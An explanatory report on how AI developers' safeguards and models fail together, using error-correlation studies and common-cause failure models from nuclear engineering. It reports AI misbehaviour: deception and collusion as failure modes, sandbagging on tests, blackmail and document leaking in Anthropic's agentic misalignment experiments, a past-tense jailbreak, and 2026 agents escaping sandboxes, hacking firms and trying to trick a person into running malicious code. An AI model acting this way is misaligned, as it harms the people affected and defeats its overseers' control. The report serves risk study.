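- **Weak-to-strong generalization** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable system.
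- **AI debate** has two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then changes them.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person break a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and then trains those AIs to match the combined result.

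They compared these with seven *failure modes*, meaning conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The technique may cost more than developers will pay. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may start faking agreement with human goals early in training. Several AI systems may collude. Emergent misalignment may occur. Checking an answer may be barely easier than producing it. A model may generalize from its safety training in a dangerous way, such as by learning to be honest only in situations like those it trained on.

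| Technique | Cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
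| Scientist AI | yes | mixed | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | mixed | mixed | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure mode. "Mixed" marks three places where Dung and Mai's own table and their discussion disagree. For example, their table clears iterated amplification of early deception and collusion, but their discussion says that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. (They also say at one point that representation engineering is prone only to early deception, although their table and main analysis include bad generalization.)

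The three techniques that are easiest to adopt, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, have five failure modes in common, and the last two match on every failure mode. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the standard training process behind all three and their reliance on feedback from a judge. RLHF, for instance, fails when a model's answers are too advanced for people to assess. RLAIF can fail when a new model is so much more capable than the previous generation that the older model can't judge it.

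Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer failure modes but are expensive, and a company that adopted them might fall behind its rivals. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well. The only failure mode that clearly affects both is bad generalization, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. But researchers don't yet know whether debate works in practice or fits into the standard training process.

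Dung and Mai's main concern is *defence in depth*, the practice of layering safeguards so that one still works if another fails. If the safeguards tend to fail together, multiplying their separate chances of failure gives far too low an estimate of the chance that they all fail, as it does for joint failures of developers.

Unlike correlation between developers, correlation between a single developer's safeguards can undermine a risk share. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each with a one-in-eight chance of failing. Its assessor multiplies the three chances and reports a risk of about 0.2%, which matches the developer's share in the running example. If the safeguards always fail together, the true risk is 12.5%. If the other four assessors made the same mistake, the shares would still add up to 1%, but the total risk would be at least 12.5%. An authority should therefore ask whether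 any assessor multiplied failure probabilities, and what evidence there was that the safeguards fail independently.

### From techniques to developers

Dung and Mai compare techniques rather than companies, so an authority comparing two developers would first have to find out which techniques each one uses and how much it relies on them. If one relied on RLHF and the other on RLAIF, the table suggests that much the same conditions would threaten both. The developers might have less in common than their training methods suggest if one had also added a safeguard with different weaknesses.

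The authority would also have to judge whether the conditions would arise at both companies in the same period. A sudden jump in capability might happen at only one. Emergent misalignment depends on a company's fine-tuning data, and two companies using RLHF may hire different raters and give them different instructions. But if checking answers turned out to be inherently hard, every company would have that problem.

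Dung and Mai considered only techniques that shape a model through training or design, and left out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance. A failure of alignment training might not lead to a catastrophe at a company that closely monitors its models and restricts what they can do.

Their table also contains no probabilities. Five shared failure modes could matter less than one if the five are unlikely and the one is almost certain. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say that neither their techniques nor their failure modes are exhaustive. The analysis is a good source of questions for an authority to ask developers, but it can't supply a correlation for a risk calculation. Measurements of how often different developers' models make the same errors are more useful for estimating that correlation.

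### Chips, cloud and software libraries

According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, the infrastructure that leading AI firms depend on is even more concentrated than the supply of models. Developers rent data centres from some of the same cloud companies, buy many of their chips from Nvidia, and use many of the same open-source software libraries.

Security is probably the main concern here. Malicious code slipped into a widely used library could help an attacker steal models from several developers at once and then remove their safeguards. A flaw that let one cloud customer read another's data could have the same result. An outage is less likely to be catastrophic in itself, though it could be dangerous if it disabled monitoring while AI agents kept running.

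*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, distinguishes a single point of failure from a correlation, in which the same outside trigger harms separate deployments. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. The proposal notes that most businesses building applications on AI models keep a backup with another provider, so one provider's failure wouldn't bring down every application. A second cloud company would similarly protect a developer against an outage at the first, but not against a compromised library that both clouds ran.

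Developers differ in their exposure to shared suppliers and software. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips. These differences are relatively easy to document, because contracts and software inventories show who uses what. An authority could complete this part of the list without settling any scientific questions.

### Outside evaluators and their tests

Many assessors use the same kinds of tests, and some outside evaluators test models from several developers. If a shared test misses a dangerous ability, every developer that relies on it may release a model without enough safeguards.

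Bengio and colleagues describe several such gaps. Researchers have bypassed safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In another study, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

Tests also matter because assessors base their risk estimates on them. A good assessor may find a flaw in a software library and report a higher risk, but when the test itself is flawed, the assessor may report a low risk because the test missed the danger.

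The problem is worse when models can recognize tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that some models in experiments have performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which is known as *sandbagging*. A model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test can mislead every assessor who uses that kind of test. If the five developers' tests have similar giveaways, such as implausibly neat scenarios, and each model responds to them, five reassuring results would provide little more evidence than one, even if the models have little else in common.

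Hiring more assessors wouldn't solve this if they all used similar tests. Averaging several assessors' estimates, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would reduce the errors that differ between them, but not an error they all make. Using different kinds of evidence would help more, such as records of how a model behaves in real use and examinations of its internal workings. Neither can fully replace the tests, though. Records of real use arrive only after people have started using the model, and Bengio and colleagues say that current methods for detecting deception inside a model aren't robust or reliable.

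Assessors can also include the chance that a test is misleading in their figures. The sum would then remain a valid ceiling if they judged that chance correctly, but low estimates would be much harder to justify. If an assessor sees a 5% chance that the test is worthless, they can't report a risk of 0.2% unless the risk with a worthless test is at most 4%, even if the model is perfectly safe whenever the test works.

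## Measuring how often models from different developers fail together

An authority can measure how often models from different developers fail together by giving them the same inputs and counting the inputs on which several fail. It can't work this out from a list of what the developers share. Software engineers counted shared failures this way in the 1980s, using programs that people had written separately, and researchers have since done the same with AI models.

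### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Some safety-critical systems use *N-version programming*, which means running two or more versions of the same program, each written by a separate team, and comparing the outputs. Its appeal depends on the versions failing independently, in which case two versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students all worked from the same specification and did not discuss the program with each other. Each version had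 to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs, and counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

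To check whether this could be a coincidence, Knight and Leveson started with each version's observed failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇. If the failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

They calculated P₁, the chance that exactly one version fails, in a similar way. The chance that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the observed failure rates, that predicts about 126 such inputs in a million, a tenth of the actual number. The predicted count has a standard deviation of about 11, so the actual count was about 100 standard deviations too high. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

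The students' common background doesn't seem to explain the result, because versions from different universities failed on the same inputs. One Virginia version failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine versions also failed on all of them. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one version. For example, the program has to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

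Even with this much dependence, the sum of the 27 failure counts was still an upper bound on the number of inputs on which at least one version failed. The sum was 18,962, about 15% more than the actual number, 16,461.

### Why hard inputs are enough

Programs can fail together even if nobody copied anything. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a model of how this happens, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the chance that a program picked at random from all those that people might have written would fail on it. For any particular input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

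P(both fail) = E(θ²) = (E(θ))² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability that both models would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 20% chance of failing on a hard input but never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.2% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0004% of inputs. Instead, both fail on 1% × 20% × 20%, or 0.04%, which is 100 times as many. If one program has failed, the input must be hard, so the other program's chance of failing is 20% rather than 0.2%.

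AI developers may have hard inputs in common too, such as an unusually skilled attacker or a task on which any model is likely to cheat. Two developers that share no data, staff or suppliers could therefore still fail in the same situations. More hopefully, Littlewood and colleagues describe how two teams' programs can fail together *less* often than independent ones would, if the teams' methods differ so much that one team's hard inputs are easy for the other.

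Using different AI systems doesn't reliably make their failures independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It asked 23 models, including several from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for programs in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The 21 programs that failed at least once formed 158 pairs from different agent systems, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

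The most common mistake was again geometric. When asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. However, none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. Diversity also helped on average, since a majority vote among three programs reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131.

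### Why raw agreement misleads

Most measurements of AI models use exam questions because the answers are easy to score. On these questions, two good models will usually give the same answer because both are right, so how often they agree is a poor measure of their similarity.

Suppose models answer 1,000 questions with four options each. Two strong models each get 90% right, and their errors are independent. Two weak models each get 60% right, but they miss many of the same questions, and when both are wrong they always choose the same wrong answer.

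| Out of 1,000 questions | Strong pair, independent errors | Weak pair, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 500 |
| Only one right | 180 | 200 |
| Both wrong, same answer | about 3 | 300 |
| Both wrong, different answers | about 7 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 81% | 80% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 100% |

Raw agreement is about the same for both pairs, even though only the weak models share blind spots. The difference is clear in how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. For the strong pair this is one in three, the rate expected by chance when each question has three wrong options.

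Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this second measure to two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models gave the same answer on average 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choices. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. (Most of those questions had ten options.)

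They then looked for features that predict agreement. On HELM, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate. Accuracy mattered much more, since two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the effects were closer in size, at about 7 points for the same developer, 8 for the same base architecture and 5 for the same increase in accuracy.

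Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An authority could look for matches like this to detect sharing that developers haven't disclosed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy directly:

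similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For the strong pair in the table it is 81%, the same as the observed agreement, so the similarity is zero. For the weak pair it is 41%, so the similarity is about 0.66. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly favour different answers aren't treated as completely disagreeing.

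Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, and a small check suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to reverse it. The researchers also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A developer that uses a rival's model to check its own may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

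Neither measure is quite what an authority needs. Kim and colleagues' figure of 60% covers only questions that both models failed, so it isn't the chance that one model fails when another does. Two models might rarely fail the same question but always choose the same wrong answer when they do.

Some wrong answers are common across all models, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for them by using other models' answers to estimate how much two unrelated models would agree on each question. This adjustment is sensible for a researcher who wants to know what two particular models have in common. An authority estimating joint failure shouldn't make it, because failures shared by every developer's model are the risk it is concerned with.

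### A high correlation among forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction website Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

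This sounds like strong evidence that the models have the same biases, but the measure produces high correlations by itself, because the same outcome is part of every model's error. Suppose half the questions resolve yes, and two people who know nothing about them give unrelated forecasts, scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. (A smaller part of Kim and colleagues' study has the same problem. They compared 20 models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings, and any mistake by the human raters counted as an error for every model.)

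Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that an earlier study reported for human forecasters. The comparison is informative only if both studies calculated errors the same way on similar questions. A more telling result is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. All three models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

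### Measurements on newer models

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement, covering 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%), whereas the rate predicted from the average correlation between pairs of models is only about 2.1%. The prediction is accurate by construction for two models, but it falls further below the measured rate as more models are added, which suggests that every model fails on the same few problems. Measuring developers in pairs would miss this, so an authority should count the cases in which all of them fail.

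Some of the 17 problems may have a wrong answer in the key or an answer format that the automatic grader misread, either of which would make every model look wrong. The best model scored only 84%, and Chen acknowledges that the grading is sensitive to how it extracts answers. But a similar excess appeared in programming, where Chen graded 18 models by running their code. All 18 failed the same 5 of 63 problems.

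The format of the test also affects how many joint failures it finds. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. But when Chen asked 79 such questions without the options, every model failed on 10 of them. When dozens of models choose from four options, at least one is likely to be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests can miss joint failures. Small tests can miss them too. Even with no joint failures in 130 questions, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures happen in fewer than one in 1,000 situations, an assessor would need about 3,000 tests in a row without one.

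For an authority, the main practical issue is whether failures are less correlated between companies than within one. Chen compared 15 models from nine providers on a mix of easier questions and on a harder exam. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better, and measured how often they misjudged the same pairs. In all three comparisons, the company boundary made little difference:

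| Task | Error correlation, same company | Error correlation, different companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder exam | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Judging answers, frontier models | 0.40 (Gemini models only) | 0.42 |

The judging experiment also found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight models. That fits the earlier finding that models of similarly high ability make similar mistakes, although the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

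*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar result when small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and errors weren't distinguishably more alike within a model family than between families. At that correlation, averaging the estimates of 30 models reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.65 independent estimates. An audit found probable mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, too few to explain most of the shared error.

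*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It measured how far several models' responses deviated from a standard on 62 tasks. The weaker models' deviations were almost interchangeable, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between the two best models, Claude and Gemini, was just 0.12. With only 62 tasks, the true correlation between those two could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.36. Even so, the result shows that high ability doesn't always bring similar errors, and that the similarity depends on the task and the models.

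### From wrong answers to dangerous behaviour

An authority can use these figures to reject the assumption that developers fail independently, but not as estimates of the correlation between catastrophes. A correlation of 0.4 describes how two models perform on the same questions, whereas a catastrophe also depends on monitoring, security, who uses the models and whether anyone intervenes in time. Two models could miss all the same maths problems while only one is closely supervised. Two models with unrelated maths errors could also be equally likely to deceive their developers.

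Exam errors are also common, while catastrophes should be very rare, and failures could be more or less correlated when they are rare. Chen's maths results suggest the correlation could be higher, because an estimate based on the average pair of models understated how often all of them fail together.

Some tests look at behaviour closer to what an authority fears. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers by putting each in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model had instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace the model that day with one that had opposing goals. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way for the model to protect its goal. They also tested the threat of replacement alone, and a conflict of goals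 alone, in which the model could leak secret documents to a rival company. They ran each test 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
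| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, the only misbehavior among the 16 models was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes this pattern, in which certain situations are "hard" for most developers' models. If such situations became common one year, that year would be dangerous at several companies at once.

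This evidence is stronger because Anthropic's researchers adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and the same prompts then worked on most of the other companies' models. A weakness that an attack or accident exposes in one model might therefore exist in others. But the researchers didn't search for situations that would affect only the other companies' models, so they may have missed differences between developers.

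The first column of the table also makes the models look more alike than they are. Without the goal conflict, GPT-4.1 never blackmailed, while Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed 86% of the time. The two Claude models, from the same company, differed just as much. An assessor who ran only the first test would conclude that five developers had nearly the same problem, even though their models responded to different triggers.

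The scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the artificial scenarios didn't necessarily inflate the rates. When the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in 55% of cases when it said the situation was real and 6.5% when it said the situation was a test.

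### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article also reports that the European Union may open formal investigations. In August, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had also seen agents from both companies take unauthorised actions in controlled tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code.

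In these real but non-catastrophic incidents, two leading developers had similar failures in the same year. This coincidence is weak evidence of dependence by itself. Independent failures could also produce two incidents in a year if such incidents are fairly common, and nobody outside the companies knows how many have gone undetected or undisclosed. One company's disclosure might also have prompted the other to look harder for its own incidents.

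If the incidents are related, there are at least two possible explanations. One is a common cause, such as a training method that rewards agents for completing a task even when they break rules to do it, or a weakness in software that both companies use to isolate their tests. The other is that both companies' agents became good enough at hacking, at around the same time, to get past barriers that had contained earlier models. The second explanation would be more plausible if the agents were taking hacking tests when they got out, because such tests involve finding and exploiting weaknesses. Both explanations could also apply, since a tendency to break rules may do little damage until a model is capable enough to act on it.

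The difference matters for risk shares because each company's assessor can measure how well its model hacks and test its own barriers without knowing anything about the other company. If capability was the whole explanation, careful assessors could have raised both companies' risk estimates in advance, but they couldn't have done so if the cause was a hidden flaw in a common training method.

Investigators could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the agents exploited the same weakness and whether they were clearly told to stay inside the test. They could also search the records of older, less capable models for failed escape attempts. Many such attempts would suggest that the tendency was already there and only the ability was new. If there were none, investigators should look at what the companies had recently changed in training. Finally, they could run each company's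 agent in the other's test environment. If both agents escaped from one environment and neither escaped from the other, the barriers would be more to blame than the models.

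## Calculating total risk when failures share causes or combine

Testing different developers' models on the same inputs can give good evidence that they don't fail independently, but it doesn't measure the total risk. To estimate that, an authority has to estimate how often a shared cause would occur and how many developers would fail when it did. Engineers have made such estimates for decades, and their simplest model needs only one extra number.

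### The beta-factor model

The *beta-factor model* divides each unit's probability of failure into a part from causes that affect that unit alone and a part from a common cause that makes every unit in the group fail together. Beta (β) is the fraction from the common cause. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the idea to Fleming and notes that it's still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

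If each of n units fails with a small probability p, then approximately

P(all fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

P(at least one fails) = βp + n(1 − β)p.

Suppose a developer has two safeguards, each with a 1% chance of failing, and β is 0.1. There is a 0.1% chance that a common cause disables both. Each safeguard also has a 0.9% chance of failing independently, so the chance that both do is 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total chance of joint failure is therefore about 0.11%. An assessor who assumed that all failures were independent would calculate 0.01%, less than a tenth of that.

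Almost all of the 0.11% comes from the common cause, so the developer gains little by making each safeguard more reliable on its own. Halving the 0.9% would lower the chance of joint failure only to 0.10%, while halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 0.06%. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps, because the chance that all three fail is still 0.10%. An assessor who assumed independence would report one in a million.

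Suppose five developers each have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and β is 0.5. The common cause then has a 0.1% chance of making all five fail, or an average of once in 1,000 years, and each developer has a further 0.1% chance of failing alone. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 0.1% + 5 × 0.1%, or 0.6%.

| β | At least one developer fails | All five fail |
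|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3.2 in 10¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0.92% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.60% | 0.10% |
| 0.9 | 0.28% | 0.18% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.20% |

The total falls as β rises because each developer's own risk stays at 0.2% and more of the failures coincide. An authority that was sure of β = 0.5 could allow each developer 0.33% and still keep the total at 1%. But if β turned out to be 0.1, the total would be about 1.5%.

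An authority could estimate β with a scorecard. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes one for control systems in nuclear plants. An analyst grades a system from A to E in eight categories, adds up the points for those grades and divides by 51,000 to get β. The result ranges from 0.001 for the best grade in every category to 0.3 for the worst. A similar scorecard for AI developers could assign points for what they share, such as a common base model or training on each other's outputs. However, the authority would have no failure records to calibrate the points, and there's no reason to think that β for AI developers has to stay below 0.3.

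### Causes that affect only some developers

In the beta-factor model, a common cause disables either every unit or none. That's too crude if only two of the five developers build on the same base model. Measuring β for each pair of developers wouldn't fix this. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several failure models that agree on every pair of components but differ in how often larger groups fail.

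The *alpha-factor model* allows for partial failures by counting how many units fail in each event. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give the formula for a group of m units:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

where nₖ is the number of recorded events in which exactly k units failed. For a group of four emergency diesel generators, the NRC uses an α₁ of 98.7%, so nearly all events involve a single generator. Two fail in 0.7% of events, three in about 0.5% and all four in about 0.15%.

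According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), the advantage of this model is that it separates how often a component fails, which analysts usually have plenty of data on, from how many fail together, which they usually have very little data on. The same separation would suit AI. Each developer's assessor could estimate that developer's risk, and someone with access to all five companies could estimate the alphas.

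When failures are rare, the total from these two inputs is the sum of the developers' probabilities divided by the average number of developers that fail per event. If 60% of catastrophic events involved one developer, 30% involved two and 10% involved all five, the average would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.7 developers per event. With five developers at 0.2% each, the total would be 1% / 1.7, or about 0.59%.

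That's almost the same as the 0.6% in the beta-factor example, but the chance that two or more developers fail is now 0.24% instead of 0.1%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.06% instead of 0.1%. An authority that only wanted to limit the chance of at least one catastrophe could ignore these differences, but they would matter if it counted on some companies to help contain another's failure.

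Ma and colleagues also describe a newer version that calculates separate alphas for each type of cause. For one class of pump failure, both pumps in a pair fail in about 1.1% of events overall, but in 3.5% of events with an environmental cause, such as debris in the water, and 1.5% of those caused by an error in design or manufacture. A single average would hide similar differences in AI, where an authority might expect a much higher alpha for an attack that criminals can copy from one company's model to another's than for a bug in one company's own code.

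### When every assessment rests on the same assumption

So far, each developer's 0.2% has included the risk from the common cause. Now suppose it leaves that risk out. All five developers rely on the same safety method, and each assessor estimates a 0.2% risk by assuming that the method works. But there's a 10% chance that it doesn't, in which case each developer's risk is 5%. The developers' failures are otherwise independent.

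Each developer's true probability of causing a catastrophe is then

90% × 0.2% + 10% × 5% = 0.68%.

For the total, calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe in each case and weight the results:

- If the method works, the chance is 1 − 0.998⁵, or 1.0%.
- If it doesn't, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.
- The total is 90% × 1.0% + 10% × 22.6%, or about 3.2%.

The authority would add up five assessed figures of 0.2% and conclude that the industry was within its 1% limit, when the total risk was actually 3.2%, about three times the limit. This is consistent with Boole's inequality, which makes the sum of the true probabilities (3.4% here) a ceiling on the total risk but doesn't guarantee the same for assessed figures that are too low.

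The result depends heavily on the 10%:

| Chance that the method doesn't work | Each developer's true risk | Sum of true risks | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.44% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 0.68% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 2.60% | 13.0% | 11.8% |

The assessed risks sum to 1% in every row. If two experts agreed on every assessor's work, but one put the chance of a broken method at 5% and the other at 20%, their estimates of the total risk would differ by more than three percentage points.

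Stricter shares wouldn't solve this. Suppose the authority cut each share to 0.02%, and all five developers met it by lowering the risk that their assessors measure. The total would fall only from 3.2% to 2.4%, because most of it comes from the possibility that the method fails, which the assessors left out. Limiting the damage from such a failure would help more, for example with monitoring that doesn't depend on the method. If that lowered the 5% risk in that case to 1%, the total would be 1.4% even with the original shares.

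This flaw raises the total because it adds to each developer's true risk, whereas a higher β lowered the total and left each developer's true risk at 0.2%. An authority told that developers' failures are correlated should therefore ask whether the assessors counted the common cause before deciding whether the correlation is a problem.

The authority can use the same calculation to decide how to respond to events. If one developer causes a catastrophe, the probability that the method is broken rises from 10% to 74%, and each other developer's risk for that year rises to 3.7%, nearly 19 times its assessed figure. The authority should therefore reassess the other four immediately. A year without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence, lowering the probability of a broken method only from 10% to 8%.

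Nobody can measure the 10% or the 5% directly. But the authority can ask each assessor to estimate the risk if the method works and the risk if it doesn't, then apply one estimate of the method's reliability to all five companies. This would at least make the assumption about reliability explicit and let the authority see how much the total risk depends on it.

### Nuclear sites with several reactors

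Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, because many power stations have more than one reactor but analysts have traditionally assessed one reactor at a time. A 1983 study of the two reactors planned at Seabrook, New Hampshire, was an early exception. A single-reactor study can correctly estimate how often an earthquake will damage that reactor, but it leaves out whether the same earthquake would damage the reactor next door and whether both would then need the same pumps and crews.

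In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi station, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup power equipment. Three reactors melted down within days. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of melting down in a year and the three were independent, all three would melt down in the same year about once in a trillion years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) says the accident underlined the need to assess accidents involving more than one reactor on a site. Assessors have been slow to change. NEI Magazine quotes an IAEA official who told a recent conference that they still have a "one reactor at the time mindset", though nearly 80% of sites have several reactors.

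Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, explain how the NRC assessed an American site with two nearly identical reactors:

1. The team listed the events that could disturb both reactors at once. These were losses of outside power, losses of cooling water, earthquakes, high winds and certain fires.
2. For each event, it looked for links between the reactors, such as shared switchyards, connected buildings, identical pumps and common procedures.
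3. It went through the combinations of failures that would damage the first reactor's core, and gave each a *coupling factor*, the chance that a linked failure would also occur at the second reactor. Most equipment failures with a common cause got 0.2. Severe earthquake damage got 1.0.
4. It calculated how often each combination would damage both cores, and added up the results.

In the fourth step, the team multiplied how often the combination damages the first core by the fraction of its triggers that also affect the second reactor, and by the chance that the second core is damaged too. That chance is c + d − cd, where c is the coupling factor and d is the chance that the trigger leads to core damage at the second reactor anyway. Suppose a combination damages the first core once in a million years, its trigger always affects both reactors, c is 0.2 and d is 0.001. Both cores would then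 be damaged about once in five million years. Without the coupling factor, the result would be once in a billion years.

The team found that each reactor would suffer core damage about once in 8,000 years of operation, and that both would do so together about once in 77,000 years. About a tenth of the accidents at either reactor would therefore involve the other. The full report on the study, *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025), calculates the risk for a site with two reactors by adding the two single-reactor figures and subtracting the overlap. Adding without subtracting the overlap would overstate the chance of damage to at least one core by about 5%. Multiplying the two figures, as if the reactors were independent, would give an estimate of one accident damaging both cores every 64 million years, which is too low by a factor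 of more than 800.

The overlap also varies with the cause. When the reactors lose outside power, less than 5% of the core damage involves both, compared with 90 to 100% in the strongest earthquakes. Earthquakes account for 53% of the joint risk. Losses of cooling water account for another 25%, even though the study estimates that they happen only about once in 29,000 years. Losses of outside power are hundreds of times as common as losses of cooling water but contribute only 14%. An AI authority that estimated β from everyday incidents could underestimate it, because the rare conditions that would defeat every developer's safeguards might hardly appear in its data.

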